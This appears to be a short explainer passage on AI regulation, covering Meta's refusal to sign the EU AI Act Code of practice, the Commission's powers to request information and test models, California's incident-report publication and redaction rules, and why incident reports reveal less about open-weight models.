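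Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in its own way, but it has not promised to submit the report required of signatories. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, once it knows what to ask for.

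In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through a records request, though from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a later investigation could recover what they removed.

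Incident reports will probably reveal less about open-weight models than about hosted ones. A company can report an attack it finds in its own logs, but it has no logs for downloaded copies.
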